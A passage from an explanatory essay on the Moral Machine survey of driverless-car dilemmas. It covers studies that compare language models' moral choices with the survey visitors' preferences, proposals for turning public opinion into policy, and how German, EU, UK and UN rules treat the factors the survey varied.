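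Goel and colleagues measured how much each character's presence changed the network's probability of saving a group. A pregnant woman added 12 percentage points, a baby in a stroller 11 and a girl 9. A criminal subtracted 10 points, an elderly woman 6, a cat 5 and a homeless person 4. They call this ranking an implicit hierarchy of moral worth, and conclude from the network's accuracy that "moral competence does not require large pretrained models".

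Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the network predicts how likely visitors to one website are to pick a picture. It has learned their low ranking of the homeless along with their concern for children. Its main advantage is that researchers can look for the parts responsible for these preferences. Goel and colleagues traced the penalty for criminals mostly to the first of the network's two layers and the preference for humans over pets mostly to the second. They propose suppressing the connections behind unwanted biases but have not tried it. When they switched off 45 neurons that they had linked to the network's overall moral scores, its agreement with those scores fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so the ranking seems to be spread beyond that group of neurons.

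Suppressing the penalty for homelessness would probably also make the predictions less accurate, because visitors did penalise homeless people. Anyone who would still suppress it is using a standard other than predictive accuracy.

### Scores for countries

A worldwide average doesn't represent any particular country, so other researchers have compared models with national answers. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) put the dilemmas to models in ten languages and calculated AMCEs for each. They assigned each language to the Western, Eastern or Southern cluster based on the countries where it is official. This put Portuguese in the Western cluster, although most of its speakers live in Brazil, so a language is only a rough proxy for a country's public. Goel and colleagues mention a broader test by Jin and colleagues, who translated 1,000 trolley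 dilemmas into more than 100 languages and compared the models' responses with human norms from different cultures.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, studied robots run by language models instead of cars. They asked four models whom a robot should help first, for example three residents with dementia or one. The questions covered number, age and status, with prompts for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. The models made 57,600 decisions in total.

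The human side of their comparison comes from the Moral Machine's own country pages, which rescale each AMCE:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) ÷ (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

A score of 0.00 therefore means only that a country's preference is the weakest of all the countries. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more people and the United States 0.68. If the AMCEs range from about 0.4 to 0.6, as the country chart suggests, Japanese visitors still saved the larger group in about 70% of dilemmas and Americans in about 77%.

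Ng and Kasneci checked whether the models put the countries in the right order. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if every pair of countries is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Over 864 pairs it was 0.086, close to no relationship. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315. In 52.4% of the combinations of model, question, country and prompt, the model gave the same answer in all 100 runs. Naming the country in the prompt did not help. Only describing the local tendency helped (0.319), and that description gives the model much of the answer.

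Even a model with perfectly calibrated odds would not score 1. If it chose the larger group 70% of the time for Japan and 77% for the United States, with 100 runs for each country, chance would reverse their order about one time in eight. The researchers also assume that countries would rank the same on whom a robot should help as they do on fatal crashes, which they acknowledge they cannot verify.

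In another test, *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) explicitly asked 45 models to predict what share of a group would give each answer to questions from 20 data sets, including the Moral Machine. A score of 100 means a perfect estimate, and 0 means no better than assuming that all answers are equally popular. For example, if 75% of people chose one of two answers and a model estimated 90%, its error would be 15 points, compared with 25 for an even split, giving a score of 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.80 over the whole benchmark. Models did worse on the Moral Machine and other choice tasks than on ordinary opinion surveys.

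Hu and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Tuning improved the estimates on questions where people largely agreed and worsened them where people were divided. For questions with two possible answers, the effect changes direction at a split of about 76 to 24. The visitors' average split on age was 74.5 to 25.5, so tuning probably fails to improve the estimates, or worsens them, for many Moral Machine dilemmas. Letting models reason for longer brought no meaningful gain. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to reproduce answers that people often give by heuristics. If they are right, a model that reasons more carefully about the dilemmas could predict the visitors' answers less accurately.

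### Matching people or being right

Takemoto treats closeness to the visitors' answers as the goal. He and bin Ahmad write that "larger models generally make better ethical decisions" because larger models are closer to the human AMCEs. There is a reasonable case for this. Such dilemmas have no agreed answer key, and a test that marks one answer as correct hides the disagreement. The AMCEs at least preserve how much each consideration counts. Someone would have to choose any other standard, and the engineers of a single company may choose badly. A large distance from the AMCEs can also reveal a malfunction. Two small models in Google's Gemma 2 family saved the smaller group more often than the larger one, which visitors did not do in any country in the data.

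The objection is that the average includes preferences people would not defend. Suppose model A matches the visitors on six factors but gives no weight to status, fitness or gender. Model B matches them on everything except whether pedestrians are crossing legally, to which it gives no weight. The human AMCEs are 0.35 for status, 0.16 for fitness and 0.12 for gender, so A's distance is √(0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²) = 0.40. B misses only the 0.35 for law, so its distance is 0.35. The test therefore ranks B, which saves executives at the expense of the homeless, above a model that treats them alike.

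The forced choice may also have inflated the human figures. The penalty for ignoring all three factors falls from 0.40 to 0.20 when measured against the highest AMCEs that Bigman and Gray's reworded survey allows for.

The papers on language models already judge them both by how closely they match the visitors' answers and by ethical norms. Takemoto acknowledged in 2023 that a question without a neutral answer may exaggerate preferences, and he warned that favouring women conflicts with norms of equal treatment, including the German ethics commission's guidelines. But the visitors also favoured women slightly, so a model that strictly followed the guidelines would match their answers less closely than one that shared their bias.

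The audit of robots has the same problem. One question has a robot choose between a chief executive and a homeless patient for a rehabilitation session. In nine of the sixteen combinations of country and prompt, GPT-4o chose the homeless patient in all 100 runs. The audit classifies a choice against the direction of the Moral Machine data as a departure, and puts it in the most severe category if the model also gives nearly the same answer every time and fails to follow the data's order of countries. When the question was whether to rebook a celebrity or an ordinary traveller, GPT-4o chose the celebrity every time in fourteen of the sixteen combinations. That answer matches the direction of the data, but many people would object to it more than to choosing the homeless patient. Ng and Kasneci stress that their scores describe populations and do not prescribe what robots should do, and that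 the data may reflect existing power structures within countries.

Delphi, a system that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, shows what can happen when a description of people's moral views is presented as a moral verdict. They trained it on collections of crowd workers' moral judgments, and it answered moral questions directly instead of estimating how many people would agree. Oh and Demberg report that Fraser and colleagues examined its answers and found that they followed liberal Western views, such as putting personal autonomy above community and religious purity. A user who asked Delphi whether something was wrong could not see whose views the reply reflected. Readers of the Moral Machine benchmarks at least know whose answers were used, although "human preferences" is too broad a label for the choices of one website's visitors.

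The distance seems most useful for flagging models that depart from the few preferences that persist when people are asked in other ways, such as saving more people. It is a poor way to rank models that already share those preferences. If a model with a distance of 0.8 matched the visitors on status, fitness and gender and then became impartial on all three, its distance would rise to 0.9. That rise is about half the drop that Takemoto's trend gives for a tenfold increase in size from 100 billion parameters, yet most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys would welcome the change that caused it.

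### What else a model could aim at

One alternative is to score models against rules that people endorse. Researchers would ask a representative sample to choose between rules for cars, with equal treatment as one option, and give the model the same options. Refusals, which the present tests discard, would then count as answers. Another alternative is to use judgments that people still hold after waiting a week, changing viewpoint and having a chance to hear the other side, which would remove some of the noise and some of the heuristics. Each answer would cost far more than one collected through a website, and the tests would have to shrink from thousands of dilemmas to a few dozen.

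We can test a model's reasons without comparing its answers to a human average. If a model saves a girl because she has more years to live, it should reconsider on learning that she is terminally ill. If it saves a group because it is larger, the group should actually be larger. Takemoto's questions to PaLM 2 were a small check of this kind, which PaLM 2 failed.

Nobody appears to have scored language models against endorsed rules or reflective judgments about driverless cars. The nearest attempt uses a standard from economic theory. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) worked out the best moves in simple economic games for two imaginary players. One cares only about its own payoff. The other also considers, in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They trained one copy of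 GPT-4o on each player's moves and reasoning, then asked both copies about driverless cars.

Both copies approved of saving more lives. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy a car designed to do so when family members would be at risk, much as Bonnefon and colleagues' participants did, while the Kantian copy gave the same answers whoever was in the car. Training on games about money carried over to a different moral question in the way the theory predicts. The experiment shows that developers can give a model an explicit standard and check whether it keeps to it. It does not show that the public would accept either standard, because the researchers chose both.

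## Whether public answers should shape the rules for cars

Governments have to choose the standard a driverless car follows on public roads. Germany issued the first official guidelines in June 2017, sixteen months before the main Moral Machine results appeared. Germany, the European Union, Britain and the United Nations have since written rules. Researchers have proposed several uses for the 40 million answers, and a legislature could accept one use without accepting the others.

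### A warning, an input or a rule

Awad and colleagues mainly offer the data as a warning. They advise governments that give children no special status to expect anger when a car kills a child. This warning can be useful even if the public's preference is wrong, because a prejudice can cause as much outrage as a principle. The data only have to predict how people will react, but nobody has checked them against a real crash. Given De Freitas and Cikara's finding on deliberate targeting, a car programmed to hit pensioners instead of children might also cause a backlash.

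In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, the philosophers Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose using the answers as one input to deliberation, in which officials, experts and citizens would examine each preference and could reject it. Awad and colleagues make a similar suggestion when they call the three strongest preferences "building blocks for discussions of universal machine ethics", but they don't describe how those discussions would work.

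Noothigattu and colleagues would turn the answers into an averaged model that the car would follow wherever the law leaves open the choice between victims. This use of the data requires the most assumptions, namely that the visitors represent the people on the road, that their clicks express views they would stand by, and that the outvoted minority would accept the result.

Harris would give the answers no role, and Savulescu and colleagues quote him calling the work "useless". They consider leaving the choice to each car's owner, which would avoid the need for a public rule. They reject this because owners would program their cars to save themselves and their families, and everybody would end up worse off than under a shared rule. They think governments have to step in, as with carbon emissions, because each person gains by letting others make the sacrifice.

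### Testing a preference against several theories

Savulescu and colleagues argue against coding the public's strongest preferences directly into cars. One difficulty is deciding whose preferences count, since regions may rank them differently. They say the Eastern cluster, for example, cared less about sparing the young than about sparing the law-abiding. This is doubtful, because the published chart of the clusters rescales each preference and so cannot show which of two is stronger. But the difficulty would still arise between any two countries that rank the preferences differently. Their deeper objection is that some preferences should have no influence however many people hold them. Smaller studies of trolley cases, for example, have found people favouring compatriots over foreigners and, in some cases, discriminating by race.

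They also argue against ignoring the public and relying on moral theory. The theories disagree even about the original trolley problem. Utilitarians, who want the best total outcome, would divert the trolley. Some philosophers who believe in strict duties would not, and a strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. Whoever picked the theory might pick the one that suited them. The theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, which change with the wording of a case just as other people's do. Relying on theory alone would replace the tyranny of the majority with what the paper calls "the tyranny of the unusual few".

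Their alternative adapts a method that John Rawls proposed in 1951, now known as reflective equilibrium. A person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and revises either one until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public, and the procedure has two main steps:

1. Researchers screen the public's answers for bias. They check that the sample resembles the population, that people understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers survive irrelevant changes of wording. Where they can, they also compare what people say with what people do.
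2. Deliberators compare the surviving preferences with the main ethical theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger its claim to shape policy. They drop a preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, even if it is popular.

The deliberators look for a policy that people with different theories can accept, rather than revising the theories to fit the answers as Rawls's thinker does. Citizens' juries would discuss the matter first, then policymakers, and elected politicians would make the final decision.

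What people say they would do can differ greatly from what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Nobody can make the same comparison for driverless-car dilemmas.

They apply the method to three of the Moral Machine's preferences. In the table, the Kantian view is that human dignity forbids trading some people's rights for the good of others. Contractualists consider what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance.

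| Preference | Kantian view | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | rejects | rejects | rejects | drop it |
| More people over fewer | rejects, if strict | supports | supports | strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | rejects | supports | probably supports | further deliberation |

On numbers, they side with the public against the strict egalitarian, citing the lifeboat survey described earlier.

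The same survey suggested a compromise on age. Participants favoured the patient who would live longer when the difference was large, but mostly preferred to toss a coin when it was small, such as a life expectancy of 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a car might save a ten-year-old rather than an eighty-year-old, but choose at random between a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old. They leave the question open for further deliberation and research. The method does not readily settle cases where some theories support a popular preference and others do not, as with the preference for the young.

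The screening step also looks weaker in practice than in principle. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine data as robust, partly because so many people answered and partly because, they write, visitors who read the descriptions answered no differently from those who used the pictures. But visitors who opened the descriptions had stronger preferences. The paper also doesn't compare the answers with responses to a version of the question that includes an equal-treatment option. On age, the surveys that did include one found opposite majorities. By the method's own standard, the preference for the young has not yet passed the first step. The preference for saving more people has a much better claim to have passed, because most people kept it when they could choose equal treatment.

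A better survey might not be enough. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare this method with referendums, using the question of whether patients' responsibility for their illness should affect their care. They find that referendums often produce results too coarse to capture people's reasons. The Moral Machine's clicks have the same limitation. A citizens' jury could ask why people want to spare the young before anyone wrote a rule.

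### The German rules and the vaccination argument

Germany's transport minister appointed a fourteen-member commission, chaired by a former constitutional judge, to write guidelines for automated driving. The members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, the head of the national automobile club, and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out twenty rules. Under Rule 5, engineers should prevent dilemmas by design, with better brakes and sensors, and cautious driving. Rule 7 gives human life "top priority" and requires cars to "accept damage to animals or property" if this prevents injury to people.

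Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another, which the commission thought nobody could program in an ethically unquestionable way. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court judging the emergency afterwards may find the driver not culpable. The commission doubted that programmers could turn such verdicts into general instructions in advance.

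Rule 9 is the most relevant to the Moral Machine's questions. In an unavoidable accident, "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" is "strictly prohibited", and victims may not be offset against one another. But "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", and people who create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

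The two statements about numbers seem to conflict. The commission followed a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked planes. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. But the commission also noted that programmers write the software long before a crash, when nobody knows who the victims will be. It compared the programming to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everybody's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. A program that minimised casualties could similarly be in everyone's interest if it reduced every road user's risk equally.

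The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when everybody is already in danger and the only question is how many it can save, and they recommended further study.

Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017) reports that on 23 August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules. Parliament wrote part of them into the Road Traffic Act in 2021, when it allowed cars with an autonomous driving function on public roads in approved areas. Such a car must have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above other interests. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. This made the ban in rule 9 law, but the act does not specify whether the system may consider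 the number of lives at risk.

### European and international standards

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published recommendations on the ethics of driverless vehicles. The group preferred to manage dilemmas through principles for distributing risk and did not rank victims. It also wanted cars to make up for the greater vulnerability of some road users.

Two years later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* set binding requirements that manufacturers must meet to have the driving system of a fully automated vehicle approved. It applies to vehicles on predefined areas or routes and to automated parking. Cars must "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". Where a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". Protecting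 people outside the vehicle also "shall not be subordinated" to protecting those inside. A car programmed always to put its passengers first, as a Mercedes manager described in 2016, would violate this rule.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated parking so that manufacturers could sell vehicles with this feature in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles remained limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The amendment did not change the clauses on human life.

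Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles under which authorised cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers must consult organisations that represent industry, road users and road safety, so the public has some influence, though through representatives rather than a survey. The act contains no rule on whom a car should spare.

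The United Nations makes almost the same comparison. A draft that a UN working party adopted in January 2026 requires a car to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the final rules on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must make a documented case that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Countries that formally object to the regulation are not bound by it, according to the United Nations' notice to governments (2026).

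*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the rules aim to strengthen public trust by ensuring that cars meet rigorous safety standards. Awad and colleagues thought public acceptance also depended on the cars' ethical rules.

Comparing a driverless car with a careful human driver works well for ordinary crashes, because investigators can ask whether the human would have braked sooner. It works less well for dilemmas, because we excuse a careful driver who has half a second to react and hits the wrong person, but a company that chose the victim years earlier doesn't have that excuse. The comparison can therefore set a minimum level of safety, but it can't settle whom a car should spare in the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

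### The nine preferences against the rules

The German guidelines and the EU regulation address the Moral Machine's factors most directly, so the table compares the preferences with those two.

| Visitors favoured | German guidelines, 2017 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Agreement | Agreement |
| More people over fewer | Partial: reducing injuries "may be justifiable", offsetting victims is banned | Silence |
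| Young over old | Conflict | Conflict |
| Legal over illegal crossers | Silence, except on "non-involved parties" | Silence |
| Higher over lower status | Conflict | Conflict |
| Fit over less fit | Conflict | Conflict |
| Women over men | Conflict | Conflict |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Partial: passengers may not sacrifice the uninvolved | Partial: passengers may not come first |
| Staying over swerving | Silence, though swerving into bystanders may break rule 9 | Silence |

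Rule 9 does not list status among its examples, but status is plainly a personal feature. Lawfulness is harder to classify. Bigman and Gray grouped it with personal features, and a regulator who did the same would forbid a car to consider it. But crossing against a signal could also be seen as an action, and the pedestrian as someone involved in creating the risk. Awad and colleagues add that a rule based on who created the risk might not suit countries where people are more forgiving of such pedestrians.

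Even the agreement about animals leaves details to settle, though a car can take care to avoid a dog without treating it as a person's equal. The German commission wanted cars to protect "highly developed animals" ahead of property whenever no person was at risk. At a UN meeting in May 2026, Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the matter to a meeting in July. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

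Three of the four conflicts, over status, fitness and sex, look less serious because respondents favoured equal treatment both in Bigman and Gray's surveys and on the Moral Machine's own sliders. Here the rules conflict with the forced-choice data but probably not with public opinion. The conflict over age looks more serious because support for sparing the young was substantial in every survey and sometimes reached a majority.

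### Whether a car may prefer the young

The best argument for sparing the young is that everybody is young before becoming old, so a rule that protected children at the expense of the old would help and burden the same people at different ages. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a rule moved a one-in-a-million risk of death from everyone's tenth year to their eightieth. Nobody's lifetime risk would rise. A person who dies at ten loses about seventy years of life and one who dies at eighty loses about nine, so the expected loss would fall from seventy years per million people to nine. People could sensibly choose that exchange for themselves. The argument does not justify favoring one sex, because hardly anyone spends half of life as a woman and half as a man.

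This extends the German commission's vaccination argument, though the commission did not take it in this direction. The commission required a program to lower every road user's risk equally, and a rule favouring children would not do so on any given day. The rule would also be unfair to one generation, since people who were already eighty when it began would face the added risk without having had the extra protection as children.

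Harris has supplied arguments to both sides. *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* credits him with the "fair innings argument", which holds that everyone should have the chance to live a reasonable length of time, originally about seventy years and now perhaps eighty. The argument favours a child over an eighty-year-old, who has already had that chance. It supports a narrower rule than the visitors' preference for sparing younger people, because it does not favour a girl of ten over a woman of forty when neither has had a fair innings.

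He also made the best-known argument for equality, which is that each person wants the greatest chance of the longest and best life available to them, and justice requires treating these claims equally. The old woman in the road has fewer years left than the girl, but they are all she has. A rule against her would also mean that the state had officially decided to protect her less on every journey because of her age.

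I find neither argument decisive in principle, but a ban is the better rule for cars at present.

A rule that cars should spare younger people would save few years of life, because a car has to estimate ages at speed and the dilemmas in which age would decide are probably very rare. But every older road user would be subject to the rule all the time. A hospital that knows its patients' ages and makes such choices every week is in a different position.

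### Driving more carefully near children

A ban on preferring children in a crash does not stop a car from slowing down near a school. Slowing down delays the passengers by a few seconds, whereas preferring the child in a crash moves a death from one person to another. Rule 5 of the German guidelines calls for cars that drive in a "defensive and anticipatory manner" and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable people. The European Commission also wants cars to anticipate hazards around pedestrians and cyclists, and under its regulation a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should take into account "the vulnerability of road users involved".

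That last clause applies to emergencies too, where vulnerability and age are hard to separate. Suppose a car must hit either a ten-year-old or an eighty-year-old, at a speed that would kill 15% of children and 50% of people of eighty. These figures are invented, but older people tend to die from injuries that younger people survive. A car that minimised expected deaths would hit the child, causing 0.15 deaths instead of 0.5. If the child had 70 years left to live and the older person nine, a car that minimised lost years of life would hit the older person, because 0.5 × 9 is 4.5 years and 0.15 × 70 is 10.5. Most Moral Machine visitors would presumably have preferred the second car's choice, although the site's dilemmas never included probabilities of survival.

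Either calculation would have the car weigh people by age, which the regulation forbids. The clause on vulnerability makes most sense if it refers to the kind of road user, since the regulation gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples. A car could then leave more room for a cyclist than for a truck without estimating anyone's age.

### Whether anyone has used the answers

No regulator or manufacturer appears to be on record as having used the Moral Machine's answers to write a rule or program a car. The German commission finished its work before the results came out. Awad and colleagues named no government or company that had adopted them. The EU regulation tells manufacturers to set their safety targets using any available accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", and the state of the technology, and it does not list surveys of moral preferences.

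The closest connection between the data and policy is Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of the Moral Machine team who chaired the European expert group that reported in 2020. He had helped collect the largest set of answers about whom a car should spare, but his group recommended that regulators concentrate on how cars distribute risk.
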